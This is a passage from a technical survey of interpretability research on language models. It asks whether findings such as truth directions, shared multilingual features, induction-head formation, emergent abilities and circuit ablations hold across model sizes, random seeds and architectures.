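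These plots show only the most prominent directions. A model may also have a general truth direction that is less prominent, and the 13-billion model apparently does. Marks and Tegmark looked for it by subtracting the average activation for false statements, $\mu^-$, from the average for true ones, $\mu^+$:

$$\theta = \mu^+ - \mu^-$$

If the data include both "larger than" and "smaller than", the first number is bigger in about half of the true statements and half of the false ones, so the order of the numbers is of little use for telling them apart. Classifiers trained on these statements also recognised correct Spanish translations with over 95% accuracy in both the 13-billion- and 70-billion-parameter models. Accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of statement was generally lower in the 7-billion-parameter model.

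To test whether the models use these directions, Marks and Tegmark added $\theta$ to the activations for false statements about Spanish words and asked the model to label them. They measured success by

$$\frac{D^-_* - D^-}{D^+ - D^-}$$

where $D$ is the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE". It averages $D^+$ for true statements, $D^-$ for false ones and $D^-_*$ for false ones after the change. If these are 0.8, −0.6 and 0.45, the effect is 1.05/1.4, or 0.75. An effect of 1 means that the model labels false statements as true with as much confidence as it labels genuinely true ones.

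The table compares directions from the difference in averages with directions from logistic regression, a standard way to train a linear classifier:

| Text used to find the direction | Averages, 13B | Averages, 70B | Regression, 13B | Regression, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statements about cities | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.13 | 0.55 |
| The same, plus their negations | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| "Larger than" | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.61 |
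| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.26 | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.18 |

The effect is larger in the bigger model in every row when researchers use logistic regression, but clearly larger in only one row when they use simple averages. So the improvement with size depends partly on how researchers look for the direction. The 13-billion-parameter model already has a direction that affects its answers about as strongly as the bigger model's does, but logistic regression is bad at finding it.

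The direction in the last row comes from text that has nothing to do with truth and only separates likely words from unlikely ones, yet the averages version works almost as well as most of the others. This experiment can't distinguish truth from likelihood, because the two have a correlation of 0.95 in the Spanish test statements. The classification tests distinguish them better because they include negated statements, where truth and likelihood often conflict. For example, the most likely country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France, which makes the statement false. Classifiers based on likelihood did worse than chance on such data.

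Marks and Tegmark also acknowledge that they can't distinguish truth from related properties, such as being widely believed. Still, the comparison within one model family supports the claim that the more general representation becomes more prominent as models grow from 7 to 70 billion parameters.

### Is the shared space really English?

The features that languages share might be neutral between them, or the model might in effect translate everything into English first. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, tested this in the same three LLaMA-2 models with a tool called the logit lens. It treats the vector $h$ from a middle layer as if it came from the last layer, and reads off the probabilities for the next token:

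$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U h)$$

In one prompt, the model has to translate the French word "fleur" into Chinese. In roughly the first half of the layers, the logit lens shows no sensible answer. Then the English word "flower" becomes likely, although the prompt contains no English, and the Chinese word overtakes it only in the last few layers. The pattern is similar at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

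Wendler and colleagues propose that the middle layers represent concepts, and that these concepts lie closer to English words because English made up 89.7% of the training data. They prefer this explanation to translation through English, although the result looks like translation. In the middle layers of the 70-billion-parameter model, most of the vector points in directions that have little to do with any output token, and the logit lens can't detect what is there.

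Results from models with other training data support this explanation. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) ran similar tests on Baichuan-2, which was trained mainly on Chinese. When this model processes English text, its middle layers are closer to Chinese words. In BLOOM, which was trained on a more balanced mix of languages, the middle layers are not clearly closer to any one language. All these models have about 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the paper found very similar trends at 70 billion. The language closest to the shared space therefore seems to depend much more on training data than on model size.

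BLOOM has a shared space across languages, even though it has no dominant language. Wu and colleagues compared models' vectors for 5,260 English sentences and their Chinese translations, then subtracted the average similarity of sentences that did not match. This reduces the effect of a single huge coordinate, which can make any two vectors look similar. In the middle layers of all four models tested, translations were still closer than unrelated sentences.

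*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) found the same thing by retraining models on different mixtures of languages. Shared representations formed even when no language was dominant.

Wu and colleagues also tested whether models use the shared space. To make LLaMA-3 continue Spanish or Chinese texts more positively, they took the difference between its activations for "Good" and "Bad" and added it to the model's activations. The English words worked about as well as their Spanish or Chinese equivalents. They found similar effects with images in Chameleon, a 7-billion-parameter model that handles both pictures and text. They gave the model an image with two coloured areas and replaced its activations for one area with a vector based on the English word for a third colour. This could make the model report the new colour, so even a model of this size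 can use a representation that words and images share.

English can still have a special role among shared features. Lindsey and colleagues found that in Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for largeness connect more directly to the English words "large" and "big" than to words in other languages. Those words depend more on features that track the language. They describe English as the default output of a multilingual representation. This fits Wendler and colleagues' results, since the logit lens would pick up whatever word the shared features promote most directly.

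### Comparisons within model families

*Qwen-Scope* (2026) avoids some of the problems with the Haiku comparison because it uses two models from the same family, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B. It looks for features related to toxic text in several languages and measures how many the languages share. In both models, the overlap is greatest in the middle layers, and it is "somewhat stronger and more stable" in the larger model. This agrees with the Haiku result but suggests a smaller effect. The comparison covers only one topic and a fivefold difference in size.

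Behavioural tests suggest the same trend. *LiveCLKTBench* (2025) measures how well models transfer knowledge from one language to another. Larger models did better in every family it tested, but the gains shrank as the models grew. Shared features would help with transfer, but so would better translation, so the result is only indirect evidence about what happens inside the models.

Model families also differ in how they share features. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares five models, including small ones such as Qwen3-1.7B, and finds three patterns of sharing. In Gemma, about 90% of features are shared before any training to encourage it. Because families differ this much, comparing a small model from one developer with a large model from another reveals little about the effect of size.

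The amount of training text is another possible cause. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compares how models that each learned a single language represent translated sentences. The similarity between models increased steadily as the training text for each language grew from 5 to 1,000 megabytes. Because no model saw a second language, some of the similarity must come from what the texts describe or from structure the languages share.

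### What researchers would have missed in GPT-2 small

OpenAI trained GPT-2 only on text and filtered out most non-English pages. A researcher who looked for multilingual features in GPT-2 small would therefore probably have found few, and might have concluded that small models represent each language separately. GPT-2 XL has twelve times as many parameters but the same training data, so it would probably have given a similar result.

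The small Pythia models were trained on more text in other languages, and the best-known findings from them are neurons specific to a single language. Gurnee and colleagues found French neurons, and Wendler and colleagues mention later work on a German neuron and on circuits that promote common German phrases when it is active. These findings are consistent with the larger models, since Claude 3.5 Haiku also has features that indicate the language. A researcher who studied only such neurons would find the part of the mechanism that identifies the language but miss the part that several languages share.

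A model doesn't have to be very large to have features shared across languages. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) studied Llama 3.2 1B, which is about ten times the size of GPT-2 small. It found features that 9 to 15 languages share, mostly in the early and middle layers. Only 540 of the roughly 2 million features it examined met its test for being specific to particular languages, though that doesn't mean all the others are multilingual.

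Testing for truth directions, by contrast, requires only English, so GPT-2's training data would not rule out such a test, but its limited knowledge might. If the model can't tell whether sixty-one is larger than seventy-four, it has no judgment of that statement's truth for a direction to represent. The smallest model Marks and Tegmark tested is more than 50 times the size of GPT-2 small, so it is unclear whether a model as small as GPT-2 small has a general truth direction for the few statements it can judge.

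## Do sudden changes in training stay sudden in larger models?

The best-documented sudden change in a language model's training is the formation of induction heads. It happens early in training in models of many sizes, up to 13 billion parameters, and there is no good evidence that it becomes more gradual as models grow. Researchers disagree on the separate question of whether abilities also appear suddenly from one model size to the next.

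Researchers use "phase change" for both a jump during a single model's training and a jump between finished models of different sizes, such as the reported jump in outliers at 6.7 billion parameters. People often confuse the two because they share a name. Either can occur without the other. For example, induction heads form abruptly during training, but nearly every model with two or more layers ends up with them, so a comparison of finished models shows no jump.

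### The bump in the loss curve

A model's loss normally falls quickly at first and then more and more slowly. Olsson and colleagues found one exception, a short stretch after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training when the loss falls more steeply again, which shows up as a small bump in the loss curve. Induction heads, which copy whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, form in the same window. The model also gets better at using earlier text to predict later tokens. Its loss on the 500th token of the context goes from less than 0.15 nats below its loss on the 50th to about 0.4 nats below. One-layer models, which can't form induction heads, have no bump.

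A single mechanism rarely shows up in the overall loss, which averages over a huge number of tokens, so Olsson and colleagues also looked at individual tokens in the first paragraph of a Harry Potter novel. After the change, models were much better at completing "Dursleys", a name that had already appeared. They were worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. No scheduled change in the learning rate or other training settings coincided with the window.

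The evidence is weakest for the largest models. Olsson and colleagues had only about 15 snapshots of each model, and the window covers just the first 1 or 2% of training. With so few snapshots, a change can look sudden because no snapshot was taken partway through it.

Tigges and colleagues found nearly the same timing in Pythia. In most of the models they examined, which ranged from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens. The name movers that complete the indirect object identification (IOI) task appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens, just before or while the models learned the task. Pythia has many more checkpoints than Olsson and colleagues' large models, but they are sparse in this period. Consecutive checkpoints are at steps 512, 1,000 and 2,000, or about 1.1, 2.1 and 4.2 billion tokens, so a change that took 40 steps could look the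 same as one that took 400.

### Does size blur the change?

Changes during training might be more gradual in a large model than in a small one, because a large model has many heads that could learn the same function at different times. Trott's experiment on small Pythia models is evidence against this. He studied heads that attend to the previous token, which induction heads depend on, in four models from 14 million to 410 million parameters, using nine versions of each that differ only in their random seed.

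At 16 checkpoints, Trott measured how much of each head's attention went to the immediately preceding token in ten English stories, and took the highest value in each model. This value rose at around step 1,000 in all four sizes. A single curve fitted to all the models explained 95% of the variation. But in larger models, the rise began slightly earlier, was steeper and reached a higher peak.

This is better evidence about timing than about suddenness. Trott calculated the slope by fitting a straight line through all the checkpoints, not just those around the jump. If the attention followed the same course in two models but ended at 0.6 in one and 0.9 in the other, the second slope would be 50% steeper even though the change was no more abrupt. Larger models also have more heads, so their best head is likely to score higher. Trott's results therefore give no sign that the change is more gradual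 in larger models, but they don't prove that it is more sudden.

The earlier onset may not continue in much larger models either. Tigges and colleagues tested Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters on IOI. Those with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned the task fastest, while the two largest learned it about as slowly as the 160-million-parameter model. All models above a fairly small size learned to choose pronouns and later years at about the same rate. Tigges and colleagues did not trace circuits in the two largest models, so it isn't clear why those models were slower on IOI.

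### Predicting when induction heads form

Induction heads form after different amounts of training in different models. In Pythia, they form after about 2 billion tokens. In *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, Aoyama and Wilcox (2025) trained small GPT-2-style models in which they formed after about 64 million tokens, roughly 30 times earlier. They measured how well a model's predictions match the time people take to read each word. In Pythia, this match is best at about 2 billion tokens and then gets worse, and earlier researchers had suspected that the number itself was important. In Aoyama and Wilcox's models, the match peaked when the induction heads formed, on three of the four sets of reading data.

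Much of the difference in timing comes from how much text a model processes before each update to its weights. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, give a formula for the number of tokens $N$ after which induction heads begin to form:

$$N = T\,B^{0.63}\,C^{0.38}$$

Here $B$ is the batch size (texts per update), $C$ is the context size (tokens per text), and $T$ is a constant of about 574,000. Doubling the batch size increases the number of tokens needed by 55% but reduces the number of updates by 23%. For batches of 16 texts with 1,024 tokens each, the formula gives about 46 million tokens. For Pythia's batches of 1,024 texts with 2,048 tokens each, it gives about 820 million. That is less than 2 billion partly because the formula predicts when the heads' scores start to rise, which happens before the heads are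 fully formed.

The predicted timing had a correlation of 0.986 with the observed timing in models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters. Model size was the only factor tested that did not significantly improve the prediction. But the amount of text per update ranged from about 500 tokens to 2 million. Over that range, the correlation can be very high even if some predictions are off by a factor of two. A modest effect of model size, like the earlier onset that Trott found, could easily go unnoticed.

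Two models of the same size can differ in how suddenly they form induction heads, depending on their training text. Aoyama and colleagues varied the share of texts that contained repeated word pairs while keeping the batch and context sizes fixed. With more repetition, induction scores rose more steeply, but the rise did not start significantly earlier or later. In runs with a context of 16 tokens or fewer, induction heads did not form.

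In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) proved that in a simplified two-layer transformer, the training time until an induction head forms grows with the square of the context length. But in Aoyama and colleagues' models, a longer context reduced the number of updates needed to form one. The difference between the tasks probably explains the conflict. The toy model predicts only one label at the end of each list, so a longer list just makes the right item harder to find. A model trained on ordinary text learns from every token, and a longer passage contains more repetitions to learn from. The toy result does not hold even in a language model with 50 million parameters, so large size can't be the reason.

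### Grokking in ordinary pretraining

Small networks trained on modular addition can grok, meaning they memorise their training examples and then, much later, suddenly learn to handle new ones. Grokking is hard to look for in language models because they usually see most of their training text only about once, but Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) searched for it in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*. They studied OLMoE, an open mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion parameters. Each of its layers contains many small networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for any one token.

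Li and colleagues counted a training text as memorised once the model's loss on it was low and stayed close to its final value. They used ten checkpoints and tested the model on mathematics, code, common sense and chemistry. Generalisation was not sudden overall. The model memorised different texts at different times and never suddenly improved on most of the test questions at once.

They did report "local grokking" in separate groups of data. They grouped training texts by when the model memorised them, and test questions by when the model began to answer them consistently correctly. They then matched each training group with a test group of similar content. In each of the four mathematics pairs they show, training loss levelled off before test accuracy jumped.

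This way of grouping could produce a jump by itself. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, and the model learns to answer 100 more at each of ten checkpoints. Its overall accuracy rises by 10 percentage points each time. But if we group only the questions that it answers correctly from checkpoint 7 onwards and not before, its accuracy on that group is, by definition, 0% at checkpoint 6 and 100% at checkpoint 7. The delays that Li and colleagues found may be real, but the sharpness of the jumps is weak evidence of grokking.

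After the loss on a group of texts had levelled off, the model used increasingly similar sequences of experts for different texts. The correlation between this similarity and test accuracy was above 0.9. This suggests the model was still reorganising its computation, but any two quantities that change steadily during training will be strongly correlated when there are at most ten checkpoints.

Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, criticise the OLMoE study on two other grounds. Li and colleagues fine-tuned each checkpoint before testing it, so the results may not reflect pretraining alone. They also defined memorisation by training loss, without a matching set of held-out examples.

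Muckatira and colleagues designed an experiment to avoid both problems. They trained models with 35, 60 and 130 million parameters for 2,000 steps and tested whether the models could pick the grammatical sentence from a nearly identical pair. For each pair, they checked whether the phrase containing the contrast, such as "the keys are", had appeared word for word in the training text. For five of the six grammatical patterns that met their criteria, the 60-million-parameter model reached 80% accuracy sooner on pairs with a phrase that had appeared than on the other pairs. The other two models generally showed the same order, though the delay varied.

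When the researchers randomly divided the sentences into groups of the same sizes, such long delays were rare. But the two original groups could still differ systematically, because phrases that appear in the training text probably contain more common words, which may make them easier whether or not the model has seen the exact phrase. The experiment also measures delay rather than suddenness, and all three models are small.

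Size might even affect whether a network groks. The 2026 paper *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* measures the smallest size at which networks with ten different random seeds all generalise later than they memorise. Nobody has made a comparable measurement for pretrained language models, so it is still unknown whether grokking becomes more or less common in them with scale.

### Abilities that appear at a certain model size

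*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) made the best-known case for jumps between model sizes. It calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on short addition, subtraction and multiplication problems until performance jumped at 13 billion parameters. In Google's LaMDA family, the jump came at 68 billion.

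Another of their examples is a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance when its prompt contained one worked example. Its developers suggested that the model's design might be the reason. Google's PaLM, which has a similar design, later did better than chance with 540 billion parameters.

Wei and colleagues never claimed that an ability requires a particular model size. On the MMLU benchmark, the smallest model to do well had 70 billion parameters in one family, 175 billion in another and 280 billion in a third. They also note that better training data could lower the threshold. Most of their graphs plot performance against training compute, which usually grows with model size.

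### How all-or-nothing scoring can create a jump

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability $p$, and the tokens are independent, the probability of a correct answer is

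$$p^{10}$$

The table shows five imaginary models, each ten times the size of the one before. The accuracy per token rises by the same amount each time:

| Parameters | Accuracy per token, $p$ | Whole answer correct, $p^{10}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 50% | 0.1% |
| 1 billion | 62% | 0.8% |
| 10 billion | 74% | 4.9% |
| 100 billion | 86% | 22% |
| 1 trillion | 98% | 82% |

Scoring individual tokens would show that the second model is already clearly better than the smallest. But on a test with 100 questions, the smallest model would probably get none right and the second none or one, so a researcher would see two models that apparently can't do the task, followed by a rapid rise in scores.

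Schaeffer and colleagues found this pattern in real addition problems. According to Quanta Magazine, the number of digits that models got right rose gradually with model size. Wei and colleagues had raised the same possibility, with some evidence. On six of their emergent tasks, small models' loss on the right answer was already improving while their scores remained near chance.

Lieberum and colleagues' multiple-choice results for Chinchilla are similar. Scoring by letter understated how well the 7-billion-parameter model could answer the questions, but most of the improvement still came between 7 and 70 billion parameters.

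Part of the disagreement is about the word "emergent". *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, asks whether an ability should still count as emergent if it jumps on a strict measure but improves continuously on a finer one. Someone who needs a correct sum can't use an answer with only nine of its ten digits right, so the jump in useful answers is real. But the jump is not evidence that larger models have a new mechanism, which is what matters for interpretability.

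### Jumps that remain with other measures

Scoring doesn't explain every jump. Wei and colleagues object that several of their tasks only require choosing from a few options, so there are no partly correct answers for the scoring to ignore. This weakens the explanation based on long answers, but accuracy still has a threshold in these tasks. If a model gives each of four options a probability of about 25%, a tiny increase in the probability of the right one can turn a wrong answer into a correct one.

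*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) checks for this by using two continuous measures on MMLU and a similar Chinese benchmark. One is the probability of the correct option. The other is the Brier score, the average over questions of

$$\sum_{j} (y_j - \hat{y}_j)^2$$

where $\hat{y}_j$ is the probability the model gives option $j$, and $y_j$ is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. Giving four options 25% each scores 0.75, and a perfect answer scores 0. Both measures stayed roughly flat until the model's pretraining loss fell below a certain value, and then improved. This is good evidence that the turning point is not just an effect of scoring. However, the threshold is in loss, which also falls with longer training, so it does not imply a jump at a particular number of parameters.

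Some thresholds follow from a model's architecture, such as the two layers that induction heads normally need. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) makes a similar argument about an artificial retrieval task that requires more layers as it gets harder. A model with too few layers can't solve the task, however performance is measured. But models with billions of parameters already have dozens of layers, and nobody has shown that a shortage of layers explains the jumps Wei and colleagues found.

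Schaeffer and colleagues themselves accept that some jumps could be real, according to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025). *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

### How many small steps make a smooth curve

A model can improve smoothly overall while changing suddenly inside. The quantization model, which Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023, explains this by assuming that a model's knowledge consists of many separate skills, each of which it either has or lacks. It also assumes that models learn the most useful skills first and that how often text requires each skill follows a power law.

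For example, suppose each token requires exactly one skill, and the $k$-th most common skill is needed $1/k^2$ as often as the most common one. The most common skill then covers 61% of tokens, and the hundredth covers 0.006%. If the model lacks a skill, its loss is 1 nat higher on every token that requires it. The average extra loss is then:

| Skills learned | Extra loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.058 |
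| 100 | 0.0060 |
| 1,000 | 0.0006 |

Each time the number of skills grows tenfold, the extra loss falls to about a tenth. If larger models have room for proportionally more skills, loss falls smoothly as model size grows, even though the model learns each skill in a single step. Learning the hundredth skill lowers the average loss by 0.00006 nats, which is too little to see on a graph.

This would also explain why the formation of induction heads is visible in the loss. Repetition is so common in text that copying is one of the few skills that affect the loss enough to be noticeable. Olsson and colleagues similarly say that the emergence of arithmetic would be "microscopic on the loss curve."

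The smooth loss curve does not confirm the quantization model, because skills that improve gradually would also add up to a smooth curve. Schaeffer and colleagues' result is also compatible with sudden changes in individual skills. Adding long numbers may involve several skills, such as adding two digits and carrying a one, and different problems require different combinations of them. A smooth rise in the share of correct digits could be an average over several sudden steps. To test this, researchers would have to track each skill separately across models of many sizes or closely spaced checkpoints of one large model.

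## Is size the cause, or something that changes along with it?

Most comparisons between small and large models can't show that size caused a finding to hold or fail, because the models also differ in many other ways. For example, developers changed much of how they build language models between the releases of OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 and Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024. Even two models of the same size, trained with the same settings from different random starting points, end up with mostly different neurons.

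### What else differs between small and large models

Each of these differences has already affected a result in one of the earlier comparisons, or could have:

| What differs | Example |
|---|---|
| Training tokens | One of Pythia-160M's name mover heads stopped doing that job after about 30 billion tokens |
| Training data | The middle layers of Baichuan-2, which learned mainly from Chinese text, are closer to Chinese words than to English ones |
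| Tokenizer | Gemma-2-9B reads numbers one digit at a time, so it needs extra steps to add them |
| Type of attention | Tiny networks with fixed attention learned to add with the Pizza algorithm instead of the Clock |
| Activation function | Models with different activation functions had neurons that GPT-4 could explain better |
| Optimiser | A 1.4-billion-parameter model trained without Adam lacked the usual outlier dimensions |
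| Instruction tuning | Researchers may put questions to a tuned model but give an untuned one sentences to complete, which changes the prompts as well as the model |
| Tasks the model can do | The 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla can't answer multiple-choice questions by letter, so it has no circuit to compare with the 70-billion one |

Newer models tend to be larger, to be trained on more text, and to use different tokenizers and types of attention than older ones. Adding more models to a comparison does little to isolate the effect of size if they all follow this pattern.

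### Pythia against Qwen2.5

Venkatesh argues that one item on this list, the type of attention, matters more than size for how many heads a circuit depends on. Besides the queries and keys that determine where it attends, an attention head uses values, which determine what it copies. In Pythia, every head has its own queries, keys and values. In Qwen2.5, a group of heads shares one set of keys and values, which saves memory. This is called grouped-query attention. If there are $r$ heads in a group, head $i$ computes

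$$\mathrm{Attn}_i = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q_i K_g^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right) V_g, \qquad g = \lfloor i/r \rfloor$$

where $d$ is the length of a head's query and key vectors and $g$ is the number of the group. Each head still has its own queries $Q_i$, so heads in a group can attend to different tokens. In the three Qwen2.5 models that Venkatesh tested, $r$ is 6 or 7.

Venkatesh compared these with three Pythia models on three tasks: indirect object identification (IOI), repeating a pattern in random tokens, and completing simple facts such as "The capital of France is". On each task, Venkatesh removed heads one after another and counted how many removals it took to do 80% damage to performance:

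| Model | IOI | Induction | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | More than 20 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

The last column covers only facts that all three models in a family know. In the smaller pair of similarly sized models, the induction task takes 22 removals in Pythia and 6 in Qwen2.5. In the larger pair, it takes 28 and 6. Venkatesh concludes that attention type is a better predictor than parameter count of how concentrated a circuit is. Most leading models now share keys and values in some way, so they may be easier to study than researchers assume.

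### Problems with the comparison

Venkatesh removes a head by setting its values to zero, which in Qwen2.5 also disables every other head that shares those values, so head counts are not directly comparable between Qwen2.5 and Pythia. In each Qwen2.5 model, the five heads with the highest IOI scores all belong to one group that shares values, so they are probably one ablation counted five times. On induction, six removals in Qwen2.5-7B could disable as many as 42 heads, which is more than the 28 in Pythia-6.9B, or as few as 7 if all six fell in the same group. Qwen2.5's apparent advantage on this task might therefore be real, or it might come entirely from how the heads are counted.

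The single removals that ruin IOI and factual recall have a different problem. In the two larger Qwen2.5 models, the critical heads for both tasks are in the first layer, which everything later in the model depends on. Removing them may damage the model in general, in which case the result is weak evidence about how the model does either task. The first layer was also sensitive in GPT-2 small. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) zeroed selected neurons there one layer at a time in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, and this damaged predictions on ordinary text far more in the first layer than in any deeper one. Qwen2.5 also depends on massive activations that form early, and zeroing values in the first layer could disturb those.

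As a control, Venkatesh removed a random head from a middle layer, which did no harm. This shows that most heads don't matter much for the task, but not that the first-layer heads are specific to it. A better control would measure the model's loss on unrelated text after removing the first-layer heads. Venkatesh also points out that Qwen2.5-1.5B gives the wrong name a higher probability than the right one after the removal. But the wrong name occurs twice in an IOI sentence and the right one only once, so a broken model that is biased towards repeated words would do the same.

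The induction results largely avoid this problem because Venkatesh scored heads by how much they attend to the correct token. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the high-scoring heads are mostly in layers 14 to 20.

Some of the Pythia results are also doubtful. Venkatesh reports "no measurable induction circuit" in Pythia-160M, although one of its heads gives 67% of its attention to the right token. Tigges and colleagues found that this model relies on induction heads to do the IOI task, and *Reading Without a Reader* found that removing its best induction head clearly reduced copying. In Venkatesh's test, the model's loss was 7.7 nats higher than random guessing would give, so it typically gave the right token less than 1/2,000 of the probability that guessing would. A model without induction heads might do somewhat worse than guessing on random tokens, because it was trained on ordinary text, but such a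 large gap looks more like a problem with the prompts or the measurement.

On IOI, the Pythia models' preference for the right name was weak to begin with. Their average logit differences were between 0.29 and 0.55, compared with 3.56 for GPT-2 small in the original study. A difference of 0.29 makes the right name only about a third more probable than the wrong one, so a small change in the logits is enough to remove 80% of that difference.

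The paper also claims that factual recall in Qwen2.5 changes abruptly between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. The text reports eight removals for the smallest model and one for each of the larger two, but the results table lists one for all three. The claim has some other support, since disabling first-layer attention cuts accuracy by 36% in the smallest model and by more than 90% in the others. Still, with one model on each side of the gap, nobody can tell whether the change is abrupt or gradual.

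Venkatesh acknowledges that Pythia and Qwen2.5 also differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe, and that isolating the effect of shared keys and values would take matched models with and without them. The prompts differ as well, with sentences to complete for Pythia and questions for Qwen2.5. The choice of facts alone can also change the result. Pythia-6.9B took 93 removals on the facts that all three Pythia models get right, but only 4 on all the facts that it gets right itself. The paper is a single-author preprint that tests one training run of each model.

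### What survives

In grouped-query attention, several heads share the same keys and values, so zeroing those values disables all of those heads at once. It therefore seems safe to conclude that counts of ablated heads are not comparable between older models like GPT-2 and newer ones that use grouped-query attention, whatever their sizes.

Circuits also don't seem to get steadily harder to break as models grow, at least in Pythia. For IOI and facts, the number of heads that must be removed falls and then rises again. For induction, it rises from 22 to 28, but the total number of heads rises from 384 to 1,024, so the share that must be removed falls from 5.7% to 2.7%.

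This is compatible with Tigges and colleagues' finding that larger Pythia models have larger circuits, because the two studies measured different things. Tigges and colleagues counted the components a model needs to keep to do the task, while Venkatesh counted how many it has to lose before it fails. A model can need many components for a task and still fail when it loses just one of them.

### Fifty models with five sizes

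Pythia's developers released one standard training run of each size. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) added nine more at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, bringing the total at those sizes to fifty. Runs of the same size use the same settings and text but differ in the random seed, which determines the model's initial weights and how the text is shuffled into batches.

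Average accuracy varied little between seeds, but the individual answers varied a lot. Van der Wal and colleagues measured how often two runs chose the same answer to multiple-choice questions, using Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is how often the two runs agree and $p_e$ is how often they would agree by chance. By the end of training, $\kappa$ was about 0.5. If there are four options and chance agreement is 25%, the runs give the same answer about 62.5% of the time. Two runs of the same model can therefore have nearly the same score and still disagree on more than a third of the questions.

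In two of the fifty runs, the loss suddenly spiked during training and the model ended up with unusually low accuracy. Both models have 410 million parameters, the largest size in the set. This is only weak evidence that larger models are less stable, because two failures occurring at random among the fifty runs would share a size about 18% of the time. A researcher who had only one of these two runs might have found odd circuits in the model and attributed them to its size.

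Coarser properties were much more stable. Van der Wal and colleagues trained classifiers to read linguistic information, such as parts of speech and named entities, from the models' activations. The classifiers' performance followed almost the same path over the course of training at every model size, with an average correlation of 0.99 between sizes. Similarly, the previous-token heads that Trott studied are more consistent in when they form than in their position. So a claim about what information a model represents, or when a kind of head forms, needs fewer seeds to support it than a claim about a particular head.

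### How few neurons recur

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) tested how many individual neurons recur in models trained from different random seeds. They kept the architecture and training data the same because they expected a new seed to be the smallest possible change. If few neurons recur under these conditions, even fewer should recur in a model that also differs in size.

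They ran five versions of each model on 100 million tokens. For each neuron $i$ in the first version, they found the best match $j$ in each of the other four by correlation, much as Dravid and colleagues later did between different models. They then calculated the excess correlation,

$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{4} \sum_{m} \left( \max_j \rho_{i,j}^{m} - \max_j \bar{\rho}_{i,j}^{\,m} \right)$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation with neuron $j$ in version $m$, and $\bar{\rho}$ is the same thing after randomly mixing the neurons in each layer. Subtracting the second term matters because the best match out of tens of thousands will look fairly good by luck. They called a neuron universal if $\varrho_i$ was above 0.5.

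Only 4.16% of the neurons in GPT-2 small passed, and just over 1% in GPT-2 medium and Pythia-160M. Those that passed usually have a clear meaning. For instance, one is active in medical text, and another is active when the previous token contains a comma. Two versions of a model could represent the same feature in different combinations of neurons, so the low percentages don't mean that nearly everything else a model learns depends on its seed.

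Size alone does not seem to explain why GPT-2 small has a much larger share of universal neurons than GPT-2 medium. GPT-2 medium is about three times as large and has less than a third of the share, but Pythia-160M, which is close to GPT-2 small in size, has almost the same share as GPT-2 medium. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that larger models might have fewer universal neurons, but leave the question open until someone trains larger models from several seeds. Dravid and colleagues' later power law, which covers many more models, predicts that the share of matching neurons falls with size. However, it implies a fall of only 25 to 40% between GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium, whereas Gurnee and colleagues found a fall of 70%. This comparison is rough because the two groups defined a match differently.

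These percentages also depend heavily on the cutoff. Nandan and colleagues repeated the test on five versions of GPT-2 small three quarters of the way through training, and found that 11.3% of neurons were universal with a cutoff of 0.4, 5.7% with 0.5 and 2.4% with 0.6. They also report that universal neurons matter more for the model's predictions than the others, which is plausible. Their claim that removing all the others changes very little is hard to believe, because the others make up about 95% of the neurons.

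### How big does a difference have to be?

*Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) warns that attention heads may also change when researchers retrain a model with a different random seed, so a circuit found in one run may not be determined by the architecture or the data. A difference between a small model and a large one is therefore weak evidence of an effect of size unless it is clearly larger than the differences between seeds.

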